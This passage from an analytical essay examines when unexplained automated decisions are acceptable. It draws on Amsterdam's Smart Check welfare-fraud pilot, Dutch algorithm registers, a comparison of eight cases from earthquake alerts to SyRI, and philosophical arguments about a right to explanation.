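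The city's research site gives a more favourable account, but no supporting figures. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it used results the city had calculated, and it published its data and method. But Lighthouse Reports could not check individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not directly compare the two on the same applications.

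Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. That would explain the extra investigations, and it would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a pilot this small. That would be a reason to test for longer, but it would not show that the model was fair.

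Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, although he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

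Officials could read the model, but this did not prevent the biases. They could see that an applicant's number of addresses had raised her score, but not whether the investigators whose work produced the training data had been fair, or whether the model would make more mistakes about women than men. The city found the biases by counting errors in each group. It could have done the same with an opaque model, and the Dutch government could have done it with SyRI without publishing any indicators.

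When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers whose errors had disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals, so the process was still unfair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Berkers's point is a good reason to test caseworkers as carefully as models, but a weaker reason to keep Smart Check, which had not proved any better than the caseworkers.

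Human bias in Dutch fraud investigations drew national attention again in October 2026. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that an internal analysis found the benefits agency UWV's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Racisme en discriminatie bij UWV* (Welingelichte Kringen) reported that the analysis covered 1,682 files and that the agency's board had held the results since the previous December without telling the minister.

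### Public registers and fraud scoring since then

In 2022 the Dutch government announced plans for a public register of its algorithms and a supervisor for them. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, said people should be able to seek redress if they believed an algorithm had been used unlawfully, according to Tweakers' *Nederlandse overheid wil met algoritmes armoede bestrijden*. The register now describes systems across the government, including their purpose, data and human checks. People in SyRI's target neighbourhoods could have learned far more from it than they did from a notice in the official gazette.

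Smart Check's entry shows how a register can mislead. It correctly lists the model as out of use, but still includes claims from before the pilot that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination. Readers can't tell how well a system performed from a register that describes its design but not its results, so public bodies should have to add their test results, including bad ones.

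Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that many entries are also incomplete. It adds that officials often do not know the government's guidance on algorithms or find it too complex, and that algorithms bought from outside suppliers are a blind spot. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed public records requests to study risk assessments and bias tests at ten municipalities.

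The national benefits office has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, but has not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The office offers these parents a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted help by June 2024. But the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national spending watchdog, warned in May 2025 that fraud investigators could also see the advisers' notes. A parent who accepts help could therefore be giving evidence against herself, and she cannot learn from the register how the office selected her.

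The Dutch government has not banned fraud scoring. In June 2026, Amnesty International wanted public bodies to stop risk profiling immediately and wanted the practice banned (Van Trigt, 2026). The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, has kept a new discrimination test for public bodies voluntary, although the national coordinator against discrimination had asked him to make it compulsory (IamExpat, *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*). Amsterdam has gone further. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

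Simpler checks are still in use. One municipality's entry in the Algorithm Register describes a check for people whose bank balance rose while they were receiving benefits. The municipality writes to ask where the money came from, and always invites the person to an interview before changing the benefit. Someone who has received an inheritance or compensation can send proof of it, and can appeal if the municipality still reduces the payments.

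## What separates acceptable from unacceptable uses

When a Dutch municipality writes to ask where someone's money came from, that person can answer before it changes their benefits. SyRI gave people no such opportunity, and a court struck down its legal basis. But few people object to earthquake alerts, which nobody can question before taking cover either. Comparing eight cases helps to show which differences matter.

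| Case | What the output was about | Could people ignore it? | How soon errors showed | Who bore them | Who could check the inputs? | Who answered for the result | How courts or the public judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShakeAlert's false alert | An earthquake | Yes | Quickly | Everyone who got the alert | Staff, afterwards | US Geological Survey | Lawmakers demanded answers; still in use |
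| Android alerts in Türkiye | An earthquake | Yes, if they got one | The same year, but the cause took two years | People who got no loud alarm | Only Google | Google, belatedly | Scientists criticised the delay; since expanded |
| Hurricane Melissa | A storm | Yes, and so could the forecaster | Within days | People in the storm's path | Forecasters | A named forecaster | Forecasters kept using the model |
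| Swedish breast screening | One woman's scan | Radiologists could overrule it | False alarms at follow-up, missed cancers much later | Women screened | Radiologists | Radiologists | An expert panel approved; a larger British trial is under way |
| Austrian phone contract | A customer's ability to pay | No | Perhaps never | The customer | Not the customer | Unclear until the courts ruled | EU court upheld a right to an explanation |
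| Houston teacher scores | A teacher's work | No | Perhaps never | The teacher | Teachers, in part | A district that could not see the formula | Judge let one claim proceed; district settled |
| SyRI | Possible fraud | No, and few knew of it | After an investigation, if at all | People investigated | Nobody outside government | The minister | Court struck down the law |
| Smart Check | Possible faults in a benefit application | No | After an investigation | Applicants | City staff | The city | Welfare recipients objected; city stopped it |

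The last column describes how people reacted, which does not prove that a use was right or wrong. For example, Wisconsin's highest court accepted Eric Loomis's secret risk score, but part of the court's reasoning was weak. Eight cases are also too few to show how often a feature leads to trouble, and several are well known because something went wrong. However, one clear counterexample among them is enough to rule out a proposed condition.

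### Testing each difference

Whether an unexplained output is acceptable does not depend simply on whether it concerns a person or an event. The systems that a court or city stopped had scored people, while the earthquake and hurricane systems are still running. But in breast screening, each score also concerned one woman, and the trial gave good reason to use the scores. Google's alerts in Türkiye concerned an event, yet they failed most of the people who needed them.

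An unexplained output usually does less harm if people can ignore it. Someone who distrusts an earthquake alert can choose not to act on it, while a Houston teacher could not disregard her rating. This freedom mainly protects people when they have it themselves. The judge who sentenced Loomis was free to ignore the risk score, but this did not help Loomis. Being free to ignore alerts also does not help someone who never received a warning.

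It also helps if errors show quickly. ShakeAlert's staff soon knew that there had been no earthquake, whereas a lender never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid the loan. Errors that show slowly can be tolerable if somebody eventually counts them and acts on the count. A cancer that a radiologist misses may stay hidden for a long time, so the Swedish researchers waited and counted the missed cancers. Amsterdam's investigators could find out much sooner which of Smart Check's flags were wrong, but the people it wrongly flagged still went through needless investigations.

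People near a fault benefit from good earthquake alerts and also put up with the false ones. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud score gets little in return. A woman wrongly recalled after a mammogram also bears the whole error, but she was screened for her own benefit, and the same scan might have found a cancer. Whether the people exposed to errors also stand to gain is therefore a more useful test than whether everyone shares the errors equally. Standing to gain is not enough to make a use acceptable, because Turkish phone users also stood to gain from Google's alerts.

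Checking the inputs helps most when people know the rule that turns them into a result and have time to use what they find. It helps families in Florida, where the Medicaid income limits are public, more than it helped Loomis, who could not see the formula. People who get an earthquake alert cannot check anything beforehand and don't need to.

Responsibility for an automated system should be clear, and its operator needs both access to the system and a duty to account for it. A named forecaster answered for the Melissa forecasts, while an Austrian customer had to go to court to establish who owed her an explanation. Houston's school district was clearly responsible for dismissing teachers but could not see how SAS had calculated their scores. Google had the records it needed to explain its failure in Türkiye, but nobody made it do so promptly.

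### Whether people deserve reasons when results are good

These tests mostly concern mistakes, but an institution might still owe people reasons for what it did to them even if its system made very few mistakes. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this claim on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests within an institution. To do this, they need to be able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes or unfair treatment.

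Her argument has four steps:

1. These abilities are very important in institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid and in which others have authority over them.
2. Complex rules and opaque models threaten those abilities.
3. People need explanations to exercise them, because evidence that something went wrong is often not enough.
4. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

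Vredenburgh supports the third step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people told only that they had scored "red" would not have known there was anything to complain about.

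The right she defends would require an institution to give the general rule and the reasons for it, and to tell people what they can do to meet it, but not to account for every calculation. Her example of a useful general rule comes from an Australian system for finding welfare overpayments, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing, and could demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to. Once she learns that the system averaged her income, she can see what went wrong without seeing any code.

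The fourth step is weaker for opaque models, which may have no simple rule to report. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that approximates the complex one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain why this often fails. A method such as LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, just as a straight line can follow a curve near one point. The formula that fits one loan applicant may be wrong for the next, so it isn't the general rule that Vredenburgh's argument requires. If no faithful summary exists, her argument supports using a different model.

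In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar focuses more on what governments and powerful companies owe the public. He argues that legitimate power requires more than good ends. Those who hold power must also have the right to exercise it and follow proper procedures, and citizens must be able to find out whether they meet these requirements.

In one of Lazar's examples, a town decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them secretly and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a resident to pick up some litter and cannot show that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger authority, even if the computer did choose him.

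On this view, a government must be able to show the political community what rules the system applies, what data its developers used, how easily small changes alter the results, and who made the important choices. It does not have to explain every decision to the person affected. The government can disclose details privately to the public's representatives if publishing them would help people evade the rules. The Dutch state could have done this with SyRI's indicators.

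Lazar accepts the objection that a patient would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, but points out that three features of medicine make opacity easier to tolerate. Trials can verify that a treatment works, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome.

These features fit the cases better than the distinction between events and people. Melissa's forecasters could check the model against every storm, they had worked with its developers, and everyone wanted an accurate forecast. In Houston, experts disagreed about whether the scores measured good teaching, the district had never checked them, and it wanted to use them to remove teachers. Google's alerts fall between the two because Google and its users both wanted good warnings, but the company's early statements about Türkiye were a poor reason for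 trust.

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that as government agencies adopt models nobody understands, people may be able to explain less and less of public life. This longer-term concern would remain even if each system had a record of accuracy, though it is hard to say how much accuracy a society should give up to address it.

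### Is there really a right to an explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They consider explanations of individual decisions, of whole systems, and those that public justification is supposed to require. They conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way of securing what people need. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

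A right to an explanation may add little if a human review or a regular audit would correct the same mistakes. Idaho's disability budgets give this view some support, because people could benefit from a review without understanding the formula.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right to explanation. It is unclear how rare they are, because nobody can count the mistakes that people had no means of noticing. For example, an audit could show that a credit model is accurate overall but miss one customer's wrong address, and without an explanation, the customer may never find out. This is a good reason to tell refused customers which facts counted against them, even if it does not establish a right to an explanation of every automated decision.

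### Holding machines to a higher standard than people

Critics of explanation requirements also say that people can't fully explain their own decisions. A caseworker may believe she found an application suspicious because of a missing document when the applicant's accent influenced her more. If we accept incomplete explanations from caseworkers, these critics argue, it seems unfair to require complete ones for automated decisions.

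Lazar replies that institutions explain human decisions without looking inside anyone's mind. They can show which procedure an official followed, what evidence she used, and whether she treated similar cases alike. A court can ask the same questions about an automated decision. Automated decisions also differ in scale, because one company's choice about how to define fairness can affect courts across many parts of the United States, while a biased caseworker affects only her own cases.

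The charge of a double standard is stronger in Amsterdam's case, because the city stopped Smart Check and returned to caseworkers who had shown biases of their own. Those biases are a reason to check people more carefully, but they don't justify checking models less.

Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, uses the comparison with people to defend medical AI that nobody can explain, at least when the risk is lower. His main opponent, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, argues that courts, appeals and other institutions make up for the limits of human reasoning, and that unexplained AI has no equivalent. Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions. A new tool may have to pass clinical trials and reviews by a safety regulator and the health service that pays for it, and doctors must then follow professional guidelines in using it. These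 bodies can give the public good reasons for allowing a tool without knowing how it produces each output.

Da Silva imagines a medical tool that has passed demanding tests on varied groups of patients, has stayed accurate for a long time and leads to better results than the average doctor. Someone then applies SHAP to the tool and gets a bizarre account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate further but keep the tool in use. This seems right, since withdrawing the tool would harm patients and the fault might lie in the explanation method.

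His defence depends on the reviews taking place, and a thorough review of Epic's sepsis alert came years late. He admits that some tools go unreviewed and that critics often find the standards of evidence too low. The defence is also hard to extend beyond medicine. The Houston school district, for example, had no comparable review to offer in place of an explanation.

Babic and colleagues go further than Da Silva and argue that people need a justification. They distinguish the reasons that actually led to a decision from the reasons that count in its favour. An appeals judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what the trial judge was really thinking. Similarly, a hospital could justify a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by his medical need, his chance of surviving surgery and his expected years of good health.

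Understanding a system does not guarantee that it deserves trust. For example, a simple, public formula for allocating organs might be fair except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand the formula, and they would reject it because they could see that penalty.

A justification works well for a hospital's general policy on kidneys. It is riskier for an individual refusal because the stated grounds may not be the real ones, as the Austrian case suggests. A refused customer needs the facts the company used in order to compare them with the stated reasons, as an appeals judge does with the trial record.

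### Justifying the whole system

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, argues that the two most popular kinds of explanation can leave people more dependent on those in power. A counterfactual explanation can give someone helpful advice, but they have to take it on authority, and the system's designer chooses which changes to suggest.

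Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to get their child back. It might advise them to stop drinking or to move. Parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them, and they would have no way to question the link between moving and getting their child back. The explanation would also blame the parents, when the system itself might be at fault.

Technical transparency creates a different kind of dependence, on experts, because few citizens can interpret a model's structure or a chart of feature attributions. These experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children reported to the authorities in a Pennsylvania county. The county published much of its data and invited outside studies. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and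 the county never publicly defended its choices to the families most affected.

These are good reasons not to rely on either kind of explanation alone, but weaker reasons to withhold one. Parents depend on a child protection agency because it can take their child, and withholding an explanation would not make them less dependent. A counterfactual explanation can also reveal a mistake in the agency's records, as it can for a refused customer.

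Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system. Officials would have to publicly explain its goals, why they chose a particular measure of success, how well the model meets it, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by standards they settle through politics, in hearings, legislatures, the press or protests. Existing law would be only part of the test, because a new system can distribute benefits and burdens in ways legislators never considered.

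One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool would search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other groups the government designates as terrorist, and the government would cancel the visas of those the tool identified. According to news reports, there were 1,400 cancellations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not explain how it used the tool, so it is unclear how many cancellations began with the tool.

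Pamuk imagines how each kind of explanation would work here. A counterfactual might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left out two phrases about Israel and the Palestinians. Other students would learn to avoid those phrases, which would restrict their speech without showing that the policy was justified. A list of the terms with the most weight might include verses from the Quran. Such a list would raise suspicions of bias, but the public would need experts to interpret it. Pamuk would instead ask how the government defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the tool, how students from different countries fared, and how many wrongful cancellations it would accept.

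An invented example shows why the last question matters. Suppose 100 of 100,000 foreign students support a terrorist group, and a tool identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. That 1% is 999 students, so about 92% of the tool's flags would be wrong. A flagged student who learned which of her phrases had triggered the flag would still not know how often the tool's flags are wrong.

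Her other main case is the formula the British government used to award A-level grades, which help decide university places, after it cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. The formula used each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and the students' earlier exam results, and was not a learned model. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most.

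In a simplified version, a school's past students got 10% As, 30% Bs and 60% Cs. If it has 20 students this year, the top two get As, the next six get Bs and the other twelve get Cs. The student in third place gets a B, however good she is. The counterfactual explanation that she would have got an A if she had ranked second is true. But then another student would have dropped to third and got the B, so the advice could not help them both.

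The government did explain that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years, so people could connect those aims to the harm done to state schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk stresses that the formula was properly authorised and broke no anti-discrimination law, but the public rejected it as unfair on political grounds.

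This strongly supports explaining whole systems, but the two cases also show that such explanations may not protect people who lack political support. The exam students had parents, teachers and voters on their side, while foreign students cannot vote, and a government could publicly defend a harsh policy against them and win the argument. Pamuk accepts that her proposal needs an engaged public and that courts must still protect rights. A public justification also would not correct one student's misattributed post or one customer's wrong address. People in unpopular groups therefore need individual reasons and appeals as well.

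Amsterdam came fairly close to what Pamuk recommends, since it consulted welfare recipients and tested Smart Check against a chosen measure of fairness. But it went ahead with the pilot even though the recipients advised against it. Officials can justify a system in public and still leave the people affected with little influence over it.

### Models that people can read

Some of these disputes would disappear if institutions used models that people could understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should prefer such models for high-stakes uses over opaque ones with explanations added afterwards, and that they usually need not lose much accuracy by doing so. An understandable model needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it, although it can still be biased, as Smart Check was.

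Good evidence supports her claim about accuracy when the inputs are a modest number of facts about a person. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. The simple model that matched COMPAS also supports her claim.

The claim is much weaker for images and weather. Babic and colleagues support readable models where they work, but note that an equally accurate one can be hard to find and may not exist, especially for images and text. Forecasters can follow ECMWF's physics-based calculation more easily than DeepMind's, but relying on ECMWF's alone would have made their 2025 Atlantic hurricane track forecasts considerably worse, at least up to three days ahead.

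Readable models seem to sacrifice the least accuracy in decisions about credit, benefits and sentencing, where people most need reasons for the outcome. An institution that wants to use an opaque model for such a decision should first build a good readable one and publish the difference in accuracy between the two.

A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if a readable model helps people get errors corrected. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 430. If a tenth of those 430 can see that their data are wrong and get the refusal reversed, 387 wrong refusals remain. The opaque model could still be better if hardly anyone appeals, so the institution should measure final decisions as well as the model's outputs. Appeals could not make up for lost accuracy in reading mammograms in this way, because a woman cannot correct the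 pixels in her scan.

If only an opaque model is accurate enough, an institution can limit what the model decides. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. Employees assess the rest without help from AI, so a person can explain every refusal. The arrangement works because nobody needs to contest a payment. It could still be unfair if the system approved one group's claims quickly and left another group waiting, so the insurer should compare delays as well as refusals across groups. Smart Check's role was less suitable, because its flags led to investigations that were themselves a burden.

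### Conditions that survive and those still in dispute

Four conditions hold up well against the cases:

- The operator publishes how often the system is wrong in its current setting, including the cases it misses, and outsiders can check the figures.
- People who would bear a mistake can avoid the harm cheaply or get the mistake corrected in time.
- Someone has both a duty to explain failures and enough access to find their causes.
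- Anyone whom the system refuses or burdens can see the facts it used about them.

Errors have to be counted more carefully when the people affected are unlikely to challenge them. For a woman whose cancer screening wrongly gives the all-clear, the main protection is a careful count of missed cancers. A lender cannot count its mistaken refusals in the same way, so it has to make appeals easier, or sometimes accept applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

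The conditions also help separate two decisions about Google's earthquake alerts. In 2023 a person in Türkiye could reasonably take cover when their phone sounded an alert, but a government without figures on missed warnings would have been unwise to rely on the alerts instead of building its own system.

People still disagree about whether a refused person should also see the rule that turned the facts into a result. Vredenburgh's argument and the Houston ruling support showing it, while the Wisconsin court thought checking the inputs was enough. The Houston position is more convincing when someone could lose a job or their freedom, because a faulty calculation can produce a wrong result from correct inputs. Karlan and Kugelberg's doubts are more convincing when an independent reviewer can look at the case afresh and change the result.

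It is harder to settle how much reasons matter when a system already works well. Lazar thinks that citizens lose some control over their government if they cannot understand why it acts, even when its decisions are good. Someone who cares only about results will not be persuaded by this, and lower error rates cannot resolve the disagreement. The disagreement matters least for a hurricane forecast, where citizens and officials want the same thing, and most for a fraud score, where the government is using its power against the person it has scored.
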